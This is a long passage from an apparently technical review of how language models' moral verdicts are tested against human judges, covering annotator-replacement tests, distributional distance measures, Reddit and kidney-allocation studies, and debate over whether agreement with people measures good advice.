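The margin represents the money and effort that a model saves. The suggested values are 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts, who cost the most. A model can therefore fall furthest short of experts, whose judgment is worth the most, and still pass. With a margin of 0.2, even a coin toss would usually pass on a set of 200 dilemmas that split judges 70–30. Benchmarks of moral dilemmas need to follow the advice of Calderon and colleagues to set the margin below 0.1 when judges agree poorly and always report how well the judges agreed.

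In their own trials, on nine of ten datasets, at least one of the six models passed, though these models are now old. One dataset contained ratings of the emotional support that chatbots gave to queer young people. Testing ten qualities of that support separately revealed differences that a single verdict would have hidden. Every model passed on sensitivity, but every model failed on four of the other nine qualities, often ones that call for emotional intelligence or an understanding of context.

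This is a non-inferiority test, so passing it can't show that a model and people are alike. The model that always answers A passes precisely because it behaves differently from a person. *From Directions to Regions* (2026), a study of language models' internal activity, interprets a pass to mean that its model is "statistically indistinguishable" from the human annotators. That overinterpretation does no harm in this case, because the model's labels matched every annotator's perfectly.

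### Requiring equivalence

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can replace a member of a group of human judges without changing how much the group agrees. The method is called the Statistical Turing Test, after Alan Turing's proposal to check whether people can tell a machine from a human in conversation. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, for a group of people, then recalculates it with the model in place of each person in turn. The model passes if the average alpha of the mixed groups is equivalent to that of the human group, so it can fail by raising agreement too much as well as by lowering it too much.

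To set the margin, a second group of people labels the same items. The margin is the difference between the two groups' alphas, multiplied by a fraction that researchers choose. He and colleagues tried the test on film ratings, where they told GPT-4o mini to answer as "an average movie watcher", and on statements by US politicians, which the judges had to assess for truth.

| | Film ratings | Political statements |
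|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 19 | 43 |
| Alpha, people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Alpha, one person replaced by the model | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Alpha, one person replaced by random labels | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Average margin | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| Result for the model | Pass (p = 0.004) | Fail (p = 0.155) |

He et al. attribute the failure partly to the model's caution, since it tended to avoid calling statements true or false outright. But adding the model changed alpha by only 0.002, and failing an equivalence test doesn't show that a difference exists. The unstable margin is a more likely cause. It averaged 0.034 across runs, with a standard deviation of 0.030, and whenever the two human groups happen to agree equally well, it is zero and no substitute can pass.

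The group was also too large for researchers to learn much about any one member. Random labels lowered alpha by just 0.008, well within the average margin. Another problem is that the formula for the p-value treats each bootstrap sample as a new observation, so researchers could get a smaller p-value just by running the program for longer. For the film ratings, p-values did tend to fall as He and colleagues added samples.

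### The AltRA-Test

Both tests need judges whom researchers can follow from one item to the next. The Scruples corpus doesn't identify its Reddit voters, so neither test can use it. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, published a version in November 2026 that needs only three or more human labels per item. It does the following:

1. Draw as many items as the dataset contains, with replacement.
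2. For each item drawn, pick k of its human labels at random, normally three. These form the human panel.
3. Copy the panel and replace one label, chosen at random, with the model's. This is the mixed panel.
4. Calculate alpha across all the human panels (R_h) and across all the mixed panels (R_m).
5. Calculate the adjusted gap, R_m − R_h + margin.
6. Repeat this 300 times. The model passes if the 5th percentile of the adjusted gaps is above zero.

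The bootstrap is *paired* because both panels contain the same items and, apart from one label, the same human answers. This overlap makes the gap more stable.

The margin depends on how much people disagree:

margin = c × (k_c/k) × (1 − R_h)

By default, c is 0.1, and k_c is 3, the panel size for which Omar and colleagues chose that value of c. With panels of three, the model may therefore increase disagreement by up to 10%. The factor k_c/k shrinks the margin for larger panels, in which a single label matters less.

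On Scruples, R_h is 0.38, so the margin is 0.1 × (1 − 0.38) = 0.062. The mixed panels' alpha must exceed 0.38 − 0.062 = 0.318, by enough to rule out chance. With panels of five, the margin would be 0.6 × 0.062, or about 0.037.

This is more generous than it sounds, because one label in three comes from the model but two of the three pairs in a panel include it. If the model gives each verdict as often as people do, then

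R_m = (R_h + 2m)/3

where m is the chance-corrected agreement between the model and a random person. Setting R_m to the lowest value that the margin allows shows how poorly the model itself may agree with people:

| Agreement between people | Margin | Lowest agreement in mixed panels | Lowest agreement between model and person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.020 | 0.780 | 0.770 |
| 0.38 | 0.062 | 0.318 | 0.287 |
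| 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.120 | 0.080 |
| 0.10 | 0.090 | 0.010 | −0.035 |

In the last row, even a model that labels at random meets the requirement. Omar and colleagues found the same problem in simulations. A random labeler never passed when human agreement was between 0.1 and 0.2, but it passed 6% to 12% of the time when agreement was between 0.05 and 0.1, and 62% to 92% of the time when it was below 0.05. They therefore recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2.

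The floor excludes random labels, but a model that scores just above it can still agree with people much less than they agree with each other. The judgments about what to do in DailyDilemmas, with a kappa of 0.32 to 0.36, would be above the floor, while the answers in *Pancasila-Dilemmas*, at 0.17 to 0.19, would be below it.

To check the test, Omar and colleagues simulated items with known correct labels. Among models that made fewer errors than people, 98% passed with 200 items and 88% passed with 100. Among models that made more errors than people, about 1% passed with 200 items. The results were similar for photographs whose contents are known. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. Nobody can repeat this check on dilemmas, because they have no known correct answers.

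The test also doesn't resample the judges. This hardly matters for Scruples, where many people voted, but in some of the other datasets the same three judges labeled everything, so a pass supports a conclusion only about those three people.

### Who passed, and who passed on Scruples

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Not every model could handle every format, which left 201 pairs of model and dataset. With the default prompt, which asks for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 pairs, or 35%. When each model used its best prompt, the number rose to 95. But a model with four or five attempts has more chances to pass by luck, so 71 is the fairer figure.

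Whether a model passed depended more on the dataset than on the model. All the models passed at guessing the star ratings of restaurant reviews, but none passed at rating how persuasive an argument was or how lonely a writer sounded. The three people who rated loneliness agreed with an alpha of 0.90, and adding a model lowered it to 0.61 or less with the default prompt.

For Scruples, Omar and colleagues used 300 posts with 30 votes each and the forum's five verdicts. These were busier posts than usual, since the median anecdote in the corpus has eight votes. The verdicts in the last column follow from the margin and from how many datasets each model passed on:

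| Model on the panel | Agreement in mixed panels | Adjusted gap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (people only) | 0.38 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.45 | 0.132 | Pass |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.44 | 0.122 | Pass |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.43 | 0.112 | Pass |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.39 | 0.072 | Probably pass |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.35 | 0.032 | Probably a narrow fail |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.27 | −0.048 | Fail |
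| Five other small open models | 0.08 to 0.23 | −0.238 to −0.088 | Fail |

Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on all 16 datasets on which any model passed. Judging by their totals, the other two Gemini models must also have passed on Scruples. The small open models score below 0.318 with every prompt.

It is harder to tell whether the two GPT models pass, because the 5th percentile of the adjusted gap across the bootstrap samples has to be above zero, not just the average. The gap's standard deviation across those samples must be below about 0.019 for Luna to pass and below about 0.044 for Terra. When Omar and colleagues enlarged the panels from three labels to ten, one model, most likely Luna, went from narrowly failing to narrowly passing on Scruples.

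### Why a panel can agree better with a model on it

In 49 of the 71 passes, agreement was higher with the model than without it. By the formula above, Gemini 3.1 Pro's chance-corrected agreement with a random Reddit voter is about 0.49, compared with 0.38 between two voters. This is probably because the model tends to give the common answer, as in the 70–30 population.

In the balanced set of 70–30 dilemmas, chance-corrected agreement was 0.16 between two people and 0.40 between a person and a model that always gives the majority answer. Replacing one person with that model on every panel of three raises alpha to (0.16 + 2 × 0.40)/3 = 0.32, twice the level for all-human panels.

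Whether that is an improvement depends on what the labels are for. Suppose a researcher wants to know what most people think. A panel of three random people reaches the population's majority verdict 78% of the time. If the model replaces one of them, the panel is wrong only when both remaining people hold the minority view, so it is right 91% of the time.

Now suppose the researcher wants to know how many people dissent. The minority's share of the votes falls from 30% to 20%, because the model never votes with the minority. The chance that a panel contains any dissenter falls from 66% to 51%. A dilemma that seriously divides people looks more settled, and someone in the minority might wrongly conclude that hardly anybody shares their view.

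The effect would grow if the researcher replaced the whole panel because the model had passed. All three tests replace only one person at a time. A panel of three copies of this model would never record a dissenting vote.

Omar and colleagues simulated a version of this problem with two groups of judges who hold different views. A model that answered like the larger group often passed, sometimes even when it made somewhat more errors than the judges did. A model that answered like the smaller group rarely passed when that group was heavily outnumbered, even if the model represented the group's views more accurately than the group's own members did.

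### Testing each group separately

One remedy is to run the test within each group, drawing every panel only from that group's labels. Omar and colleagues did this with DICES-350, in which 123 people judged the safety of a chatbot's side of 350 conversations. They divided the judges into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race.

Four models passed the test on the whole pool of judges: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemma-3-12B. Only Gemma-3-12B, a small model that did badly on Scruples, also passed in all 13 groups of judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Terra failed only among the 22 Latinx judges, and Luna failed in that group and two others.

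Omar and colleagues conclude that testing each group separately reveals a misalignment that the pooled test averages out. The evidence is rather weak, because all the failures were narrow and a model that is equally good for everyone has 13 chances to fail by bad luck. Failing a non-inferiority test also doesn't show that the model is worse.

The margin may also have contributed. Latinx judges agreed with one another the most, with an alpha of 0.25, and so had the smallest margin, while White judges agreed the least, at 0.14, and had the largest. In eight of the 13 groups, human agreement was below the recommended minimum of 0.2, so a pass in those groups means little. Group-wise testing is still a good idea for moral dilemmas, but it needs groups whose members agree reasonably well and enough dilemmas to distinguish a real failure from a narrow one.

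The three tests also give different results on DICES. Of the 11 models, nine passed the Alternative Annotator Test, four passed the AltRA-Test and two passed the Statistical Turing Test. Gemma-3-12B failed the Statistical Turing Test because it raised agreement. Across nine datasets that suit both the Alternative Annotator Test and the AltRA-Test, the two tests gave the same result in 68 of 94 cases. A paper that reports a pass should therefore state which test and margin it used.

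### Equivalence, and errors that leave agreement unchanged

Omar and colleagues suggest an equivalence version of the AltRA-Test for when researchers don't know which group each judge belongs to. A model passes only if the mixed panels' agreement is within the margin of the human panels' agreement, whether higher or lower. Gemini 3.1 Pro would fail on Scruples because it raised agreement by 0.07, more than the margin of 0.062. A model may fail this version just because it is more consistent than people are.

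The equivalence version needs much more data. In simulations with a slightly wider margin (c = 0.125), models that made exactly as many errors as people passed only 7% of the time with 100 items and 52% of the time with 300.

Even with unlimited data, it checks only how often the model agrees with people and not where it disagrees. Suppose 30% of a set of 70–30 dilemmas are about money. A model that always takes the minority's side on those, and the majority's side on everything else, agrees with a random person

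0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58

of the time, exactly as often as another person would. With enough dilemmas, it would pass both versions of the AltRA-Test, although most people would reject everything it said about money. Testing each topic separately would expose this, just as testing each group can expose a model that ignores a minority.

Such a breakdown doesn't help if the model and the judges make the same mistake. Omar and colleagues simulated judges who, when they erred, tended to pick the same wrong label. If the model shared this tendency, its errors matched theirs and counted as agreement. If only the people had it, about 9% of the models that were more accurate than people failed the test. Reddit's voters usually hear one side of a quarrel, and some of them surely trust it too much. If a model replied that it needed to hear the other side, it would lower the panel's agreement and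 might fail the test for that reason.

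## Comparing the spread of human opinion with the spread of model answers

A model that replaces one judge on a panel gives one verdict per dilemma. Researchers can also check whether the model's answers divide in the same way as people's, such as 70% for A and 30% for B. This match is called *distributional agreement*, and researchers can measure it in several ways.

### Three ways to measure the distance

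Suppose people split 70–30 and the model gives A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. *Total variation distance* adds up the differences between the shares and halves the total:

TV = ½ × (|0.7 − 0.9| + |0.3 − 0.1|) = 0.20

Total variation distance runs from 0, when the human and model answers are split identically, to 1, when they have no verdict in common. With two possible verdicts, it is the absolute difference between the share of human answers and the share of model answers that chose a given verdict.

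*Jensen-Shannon divergence* compares both splits with the midpoint between them, here 80–20. It uses the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how poorly one split predicts answers drawn from another:

KL(people, midpoint) = 0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.8) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.2) = 0.041

KL(model, midpoint) = 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.2) = 0.053

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average of the two, 0.047.

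*Cross-entropy* treats the model's split as a forecast of how a random person will vote:

cross-entropy = −(0.7 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.3 × log₂ 0.1) = 1.10

Lower cross-entropy is better, but even a model that matched the 70–30 split exactly would score 0.88 rather than zero, because nobody can predict which person will dissent. Cross-entropy is a *proper scoring rule*, as Jo (2026) notes in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, so a model gets its best expected score by giving the true shares. Agreement with single verdicts doesn't have this property, since it rewards always giving the majority answer.

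| Model's split, when people split 70–30 | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70–30 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 |
| 50–50 | 0.20 | 0.030 | 1.00 |
| 90–10 | 0.20 | 0.047 | 1.10 |
| 100–0 | 0.30 | 0.169 | Infinite |

When human judges split 70–30, total variation is the same for a model that splits 50–50 as for one that splits 90–10. The other two measures penalise the overconfident 90–10 model more, and cross-entropy is infinite for a model that assigns zero probability to a verdict some people gave.

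### Where the model's split comes from

Researchers can put the same dilemma to a model many times and count its verdicts. This repeated sampling measures the spread of verdicts that many users asking the same question would receive.

Evaluators can also read the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token, the unit of text it writes in. If the model answers immediately with a single letter, the answer frequencies from repeated sampling would approach these probabilities, which take only one query to obtain. The probabilities are much less informative for a model that reasons before answering, because its verdict then depends on the reasoning it happens to write.

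The third way is to ask the model to estimate what percentage of people would give each verdict. This measures how accurately it predicts public opinion. A model might correctly estimate that 40% of people disagree with the majority and still give the majority verdict every time someone asks for advice.

The choice of method can change the result completely. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, asked models to match how groups such as Democrats or women answered questions about politics, culture and books. They collected token probabilities and stated estimates, and they also had models write out 30 simulated answers in one reply. The table gives the average total variation distance from the real groups:

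| Model | Stated split | 30 answers in one reply | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Giving every answer an equal share would have scored 0.363, better than the token probabilities, which were too concentrated on one or two answers. Even when Meister and colleagues told a model how often a biased coin lands heads and asked it to simulate a flip, its token probabilities didn't match that rate. Adjusting the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are, reduced GPT-4's distance score from 0.550 to 0.273.

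Meister and colleagues conclude that models can describe a spread of opinion better than they can simulate it. Part of this gap may arise because the simulation has only 30 answers. Even 30 random draws from the true split would differ from it by 0.115 on average. If that error combined with GPT-3.5's error of 0.291 for describing the spread in the usual way, as the square root of the summed squares, the result would be about 0.31, close to the 0.318 observed for simulation. The same calculation for Claude Opus gives 0.25, well below the observed 0.325, so its difficulty with simulation seems real.

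### Human shares are estimates too

The human side of the comparison has the same problem. If a community is evenly divided and 20 of its members vote, the observed share misses the true 50% by about 0.09 on average. For a true share p and n votes, the average miss is roughly

0.80 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

A model that correctly gave the split as 50–50 would appear to be 0.09 away from people. If researchers instead sampled the model 20 times, random variation in its answers would raise the apparent distance to about 0.125, even though its underlying split would still match people's exactly.

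Researchers can estimate how much distance to expect from chance by randomly dividing the human votes into two halves and comparing them. With 20 votes on an evenly split dilemma, two halves of ten differ by about 0.18 on average. This is twice the expected distance between all 20 votes and a model that states the true split exactly. Halving the number of votes multiplies the random error by √2, and comparing two noisy halves instead of one noisy sample with the truth multiplies it by √2 again. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) checked this rule against survey data and found that real halves differed by only 1% to 2% more than predicted.

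*LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) shows why the comparison is useful. On its detailed set of labels, the total variation distance between a group of models and the human annotators was 0.49, only slightly more than the 0.45 between random halves of the annotators. On a coarser set of labels, the models' distance was smaller, at 0.32, but the human halves were just 0.19 apart, so the models were further from matching the agreement between the human halves.

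A model can also match the answers of half the respondents better than the other half does, because its predictions have no sampling noise of their own. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) reports, in its results on ideology, a correlation of 0.35 between two halves of the respondents and 0.47 between one half and a model trained on earlier survey data.

Subtracting the expected noise from the observed distance usually removes too much. Suppose a model's true error is 0.20 on an evenly split dilemma with 20 votes. Random error sometimes increases the observed distance and sometimes reduces it, so the average is still about 0.20. Subtracting the expected noise of 0.09 would leave 0.11, little more than half the true error. Subtraction does work for squared differences, because noise adds p(1 − p)/n on average and researchers can estimate that amount. Cross-entropy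 needs no correction because it averages over individual votes, so a small sample doesn't bias it.

How many judges a benchmark needs per dilemma depends on its purpose. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, used sentence pairs that 100 people had each labeled for whether one sentence follows from the other. Training a model on the label shares from ten people gave most of the possible improvement in KL divergence, but the model needed shares from 20 to 50 people to learn which items divide opinion. The numbers may differ for moral dilemmas, but three to five judges will probably not be enough to tell a controversial dilemma from an easy one.

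### The Moral Dilemma Dataset

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest direct test on moral advice. Its Moral Dilemma Dataset contains 1,618 dilemmas posted on "Am I the Asshole?" in the second half of 2024, with 51,776 votes, or 32 per dilemma. Russo and colleagues kept only the two main verdicts and treated them as "acceptable" and "unacceptable".

GPT-4o-mini rewrote each post to remove the forum's wording, and the researchers discarded any rewrite the model still classified as a Reddit post, which left 7.2% of the original posts. Rewriting also reduced flattery. On the original posts, the models' KL divergence from the voters was 0.12 when more than 90% of voters sided with the post's author, but above 0.35 when more than 90% blamed the author. On the rewritten posts, the figures were 0.12 and 0.14. But people had voted on the original stories,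 which may have included details the models never saw, although readers of the two versions mostly agreed on the basic facts.

Each model judged each dilemma as many times as people had voted on it. The score is the difference between the model's share of "acceptable" verdicts and the human share. The best single model, OpenAI's o1, differed from people by 0.23 on average, and the worst, DBRX, by 0.34. A council that drew its verdicts from all the models did slightly better, at 0.22. Telling models to answer as Reddit users of a certain age and gender didn't help.

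Russo and colleagues then sorted the dilemmas by consensus, the share of voters in the majority. The models' answers were close to people's when consensus was above 90%. When people were almost evenly divided, the distance rose to about 0.30 for the council and 0.34 for the GPT models, which often gave the same verdict nearly every time. Each of the five consensus levels has nearly the same number of dilemmas, so the council's distance on the other four must average about 0.20.

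### How much of the fall is chance

With 32 votes and 32 model answers, even a model that knew the true split would look worse on divided dilemmas, because shares near 50% vary more from sample to sample. The table shows the distances one would expect from three imaginary models, using the middle of each consensus level:

| Share of people in the majority | Always gives the majority verdict | Always states 50–50 | Knows the true split, sampled 32 times |
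|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 60–70% | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 70–80% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 80–90% | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| 90–100% | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

Sampling noise explains little of the fall in agreement. The council's distance is 0.10 higher on the most divided dilemmas than on the rest, and noise would account for at most about 0.025 of that difference.

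Decisiveness explains the fall much better. A model that gave the majority's answer every time it was asked would still go from 0.05 on the clearest dilemmas to 0.45 on the most divided ones, so the fall doesn't show that models misunderstand difficult dilemmas.

The averages make the models look worse. The GPT models average 0.25, the same score a model would get by always siding with the majority or by answering 50–50 to every dilemma without reading it. The council's 0.22 is only slightly better.

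These calculations depend on the consensus levels matching their labels. The published counts (324, 324, 324, 323 and 323) exactly match an even division of 1,618 dilemmas into fifths. Levels of fixed width would be unlikely to have such even counts unless the researchers had balanced them deliberately, which the paper doesn't describe.

### Sixty values, and a method for spreading the answers

People and models also explained their verdicts. Russo and colleagues used software to extract 3,783 expressions of values from these explanations, such as "emotional well-being of your brother". A clustering program, a language model and five human annotators reduced these to 60 values.

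Nine of the ten most common values were the same for people and models, but the models' mentions were far more concentrated. Their top ten made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. This difference is too large to dismiss, though some of it may reflect style. Models tend to write in general terms that are easy to classify as "autonomy" or "care", while a Reddit voter may write that someone's brother should get a job.

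To broaden the models' answers, Russo and colleagues developed *Dynamic Moral Profiling*. For each topic, such as family or money, they estimated how often people mention each value. They then used these frequencies to draw random sets of weighted values, and told the model to judge the dilemma by a different set each time. The average distance fell from 0.22 to 0.08, and from 0.31 to 0.05 on the most divided dilemmas. The top ten values' share of mentions fell to 51.3%, although models are likely to mention more values when their instructions list them.

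The improvement in verdicts is suspiciously good. The average distance of 0.08 is about what a model would get if it were given the true split of every dilemma. On the most divided dilemmas, even a model given the observed share should land about 0.07 from it with 32 independent answers, so 0.05 should not be achievable. Perhaps the researchers combined answers from several runs, which would reduce the noise. On 300 new dilemmas, the distance fell from 0.24 to 0.11, which is more believable and still a large improvement.

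Some of this improvement could come from making the model less decisive. Kohli found that training a model to be less certain about everything reduced its KL divergence from human opinion from 0.226 to 0.175 but made it no better at identifying controversial items. Training on the real shares reduced the divergence to 0.136 and made the model better at identifying those items. In the Moral Dilemma Dataset, random profiles based on six broad moral foundations, such as care and loyalty, brought no improvement, which suggests that randomness alone isn't enough. A stricter check would give models the 60 values with their frequencies shuffled between topics.

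### Using several models as a crowd

The council's small advantage fits an earlier result from the same forum. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, gave seven models 10,826 posts and let them choose any of the forum's five verdicts. They treated the verdict in the most popular comment as the forum's verdict.

GPT-4 agreed most with the forum, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.34. The two cleared the author at nearly the same rate, GPT-4 in 75% of posts and the forum in 76%. But that alpha means they gave the same verdict on only about 73% of posts, compared with about 60% expected by chance. Matching the spread of verdicts across a whole benchmark is therefore much easier than matching it on each dilemma.

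The other models differed widely in how often they blamed a post's author. Llama 2 did so in 79% of posts and Mistral 7B in 6%. Most models' answers agreed far more across repeated runs than with other models' answers. Claude Haiku, for example, had an alpha of 0.89 across three runs but no more than 0.33 with any other model.

The number of models that cleared the post's author rose with the share of commenters who did. For the larger models, the number of clearing verdicts among three repeated answers from a single model rose with it too. Disagreement among models therefore contains some information about disagreement among people. Sachdeva and van Nuenen describe this as an ensemble approximating the forum's consensus, but the correlation doesn't show that the shares match. When five of the seven models clear the author, the share of commenters who agree need not be 71%. All seven models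 are now old, and the small ones performed so badly that their verdicts mainly reflect their own biases.

### Which people the model resembles

*How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025) examines which groups of people models resemble most, using 400 rules of thumb such as "It is good to be patient." For each rule, 50 of 100 American participants and 11 models were asked what portion of people probably agree with it, with five options from under 1% to over 90%. The score was the number of options separating the model's answer from the most common answer in each demographic group.

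Nine of the 11 models were closest to people aged 18 to 29, and the other two were closest to people aged 30 to 39. Eight models were closest to the $75,000 to $100,000 income group, and three to the group under $30,000. Every model was closest to people who had never married and had no children. Galarnyk and colleagues conclude that models align most with younger, wealthier adults.

The groups are too small to support much of this. Only 11 people were aged 50 to 69, so about five or six of them answered on a typical rule. The most common answer among six people depends partly on chance, which makes the small group look further from any model. People who had never married and people without children were also the largest groups in their categories. Group size can't be the whole explanation, since the 18-to-29 group was smaller than the 30-to-39 group, but the researchers could have removed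 the effect of size by drawing equally large samples from each group. The 100 people agreed with one another no more than chance would predict (alpha was −0.03).

The question also limits the conclusion, because people and the model were both estimating what others think. A match with young adults therefore means that the model's estimates of public opinion are similar to theirs, but not necessarily that its moral judgments are. To find out whose verdicts a model matches, researchers would have to ask people and the model for their own verdicts and score them within each group, as in the group-wise replacement tests.

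### Models that rarely hesitate

People sometimes decline to choose, which a benchmark with two options can't record. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on who should receive a donated kidney. One part used 14 pairs of patients who differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. People went against the majority in 17.3% of their choices. Eight models, each answering the whole set 60 times, did so in 0.2% to 6.2% of theirs.

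Raising the temperature hardly increased the variation in GPT-4o's answers. At a temperature of 2, twice the usual value, it still made the same choice all ten times for 12 of the 14 pairs.

The models' consistency would matter less if their choices always matched the majority's. On choices that an earlier experiment had shown to be controversial, including some from Boerstler and colleagues, most models often chose the patient whom most people passed over. These models gave more weight to the years of life a transplant would add and less to time on the waiting list.

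The researchers also added an option to flip a coin. People used it across nearly all the scenarios, while most models almost never did. Changing the option to "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference. These models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are no longer current, so newer ones may choose such options more often.

Dickerson and colleagues defend comparing one model with a crowd by arguing that a single deployed model answers many people, so a community would experience its spread of answers. That is a good reason to measure the spread. But a single person asked 60 times would also mostly repeat one answer, so a narrow spread doesn't make the model less human than an individual with firm views.

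Fine-tuning, or further training, on 3,960 choices by 132 people made four small models better at predicting new choices by the same people. The best, Qwen-3-14B, improved from 58% to 77%, about the same as a simple decision tree trained on the same data. The models also began to flip coins, but in more than 60% of those cases the person had made a choice. They also missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin.

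Dickerson and colleagues treat these misses as a failure to learn when to hesitate, but a model that flips a coin exactly as often as people do could score almost as badly. Suppose 30% of people flip a coin in every scenario, and nothing in the scenario indicates which people. A model that also flips 30% of the time will miss 70% of the people who flipped, and 70% of its own flips will be for people who didn't. A fairer test would compare the model's share of coin flips with the human share in each scenario.

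### Reproducing the split, reporting it or taking a side

A model that reproduces the human split is useful for simulating a survey, but it makes a strange adviser. If 70% of people favour A, an adviser that answers at random in the same proportion will tell 30% of its users to do B, and these won't be the 30% who would favour B after thinking about it. Each user sees one confident answer and learns nothing about the disagreement. A user who asks again may get the opposite advice for no reason.

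Training a model to reproduce opinion may also make it worse in other ways. *SimBench* (2025), which tested 45 models on 20 datasets, found a tradeoff between the usual training of chatbots and their ability to simulate diverse opinions. Jo fine-tuned a small model on the share of survey respondents who gave each answer, which brought its answers to new questions closer to people's, but a version trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* became worse at creative writing.

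An adviser could instead report the split: "About 70% of people on this forum would side with you." This gives the user more information, and stated estimates were the most accurate method in Meister and colleagues' experiments. But the adviser has to say whose opinion it is estimating and how uncertain the estimate is. Chen and colleagues also found that a reported split can sway people in the minority, even though a majority on Reddit gives them little reason to change their minds.

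Users often want a model to take a side, and doing so is harmless enough when nearly everybody agrees. On a divided dilemma, a bare verdict makes one reasonable view look like the settled answer, and Dickerson and colleagues worry that this leaves people less able to contest it. Flipping a coin isn't obviously better. Hosseini suggests in Fetzer's article *Who gets the kidney?* (2026) that people may express indecision because they don't want to be responsible for the outcome. An adviser has no good reason to copy indecision that comes from that motive.

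When a dilemma divides people, the most sensible answer is probably a recommendation that also explains why many would disagree with it. Researchers use the term *Overton pluralism* for covering the range of reasonable views in a single answer, after the "Overton window" of acceptable political opinions. A distributional score can't assess such an answer because it counts only the verdict.

Russo and colleagues merged several value profiles into one explanation and had 100 people compare it with an ordinary model's explanation on five dilemmas each. Readers rated the merged version 0.35 points higher on a seven-point scale for reflecting several perspectives, and rated the two about equally useful and clear. They preferred the merged version 51.6% of the time. The paper reports this as a significant preference (p = 0.032), but in 500 choices, a gap at least that large would arise by chance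 about half the time.

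## Whether agreement with people is a measure of good moral advice

If popular opinion is a poor guide to what someone should do, a model could reproduce the split of opinion on every dilemma and still give bad advice. Most researchers still measure agreement. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that test the moral competence of language models, and 52 of them compared the model's judgments with a reference, such as the answers of crowd workers or experts. All but one asked for verdicts, and only three tested whether a model notices that it needs more information.

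### The case for agreement

People who follow moral advice have to live with how others react. The woman whose partner, Finn, takes walks with his former girlfriend will suffer if she follows advice to do something that all her friends and family find outrageous, however good the theory behind it. An adviser who knows how others will react can at least warn her.

Moral questions also have no test like a biopsy that can settle who is right. Someone who thinks the majority is wrong about Finn has to appeal to other human judgments, perhaps those of philosophers or the majority's own views about similar cases.

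Finally, a model that contradicts nearly everybody has probably made a mistake. When GPT-4o-mini condemned someone for closing an elevator door on a mosquito, it had surely misread the sentence. But this argument gets weaker as opinion becomes more divided. If people split 55–45, siding with the minority is hardly evidence of a mistake, and people often want advice most on dilemmas like these.

### The case against

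Majorities have been badly wrong about moral questions such as slavery, which had wide support in many societies. A model built to match opinion there would have scored well by defending it. Defenders of agreement can reply that people eventually corrected this error by using human judgment, and that nobody has a list of today's errors to build a better answer key from. The lack of such a list is a good reason to be modest about any answer key, including one made from votes.

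Snoswell and colleagues object to the votes themselves. On most complicated moral questions, they argue, reasonable people disagree, and combining their answers can produce a set of views that no reasonable person would hold. Suppose three judges consider whether Finn was wrong not to mention the walks:

| | Would his partner want to know? | Must people tell their partners such things? | Was Finn wrong? |
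|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bo | Yes | No | No |
| Clara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority answers to the three questions are inconsistent, even though each judge's own answers are consistent. A model that matched the majority on all three would therefore contradict itself and still get a perfect score.

Snoswell and colleagues prefer to test whether a model is reasonable. In their account, a reasonable adviser reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, gives adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. They count 28 papers that test consistency and 10 that test whether verdicts are reasonable, although they later describe the acceptable range as "still untouched".

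Somebody has to decide where the range of acceptable verdicts ends. Researchers could accept any verdict that at least 10% of people give, but they would need large panels. With eight votes, the median in the Scruples corpus, a verdict with 10% support gets no votes 43% of the time. With 32 votes, this falls to 3%. A popular verdict might also be unreasonable. If experts set the limits instead, they become the reference panel, and they may disagree too.

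Another objection is that predicting verdicts is different from reasoning well. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) draw a comparison with mathematics. A program that perfectly predicted people's answers to arithmetic questions would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that multiplying always makes a number larger. The comparison is useful, but it depends on moral questions having answers independent of what people think, which some defenders of agreement would deny. The woman does need a prediction, however, if she wants to know how her sister will react.

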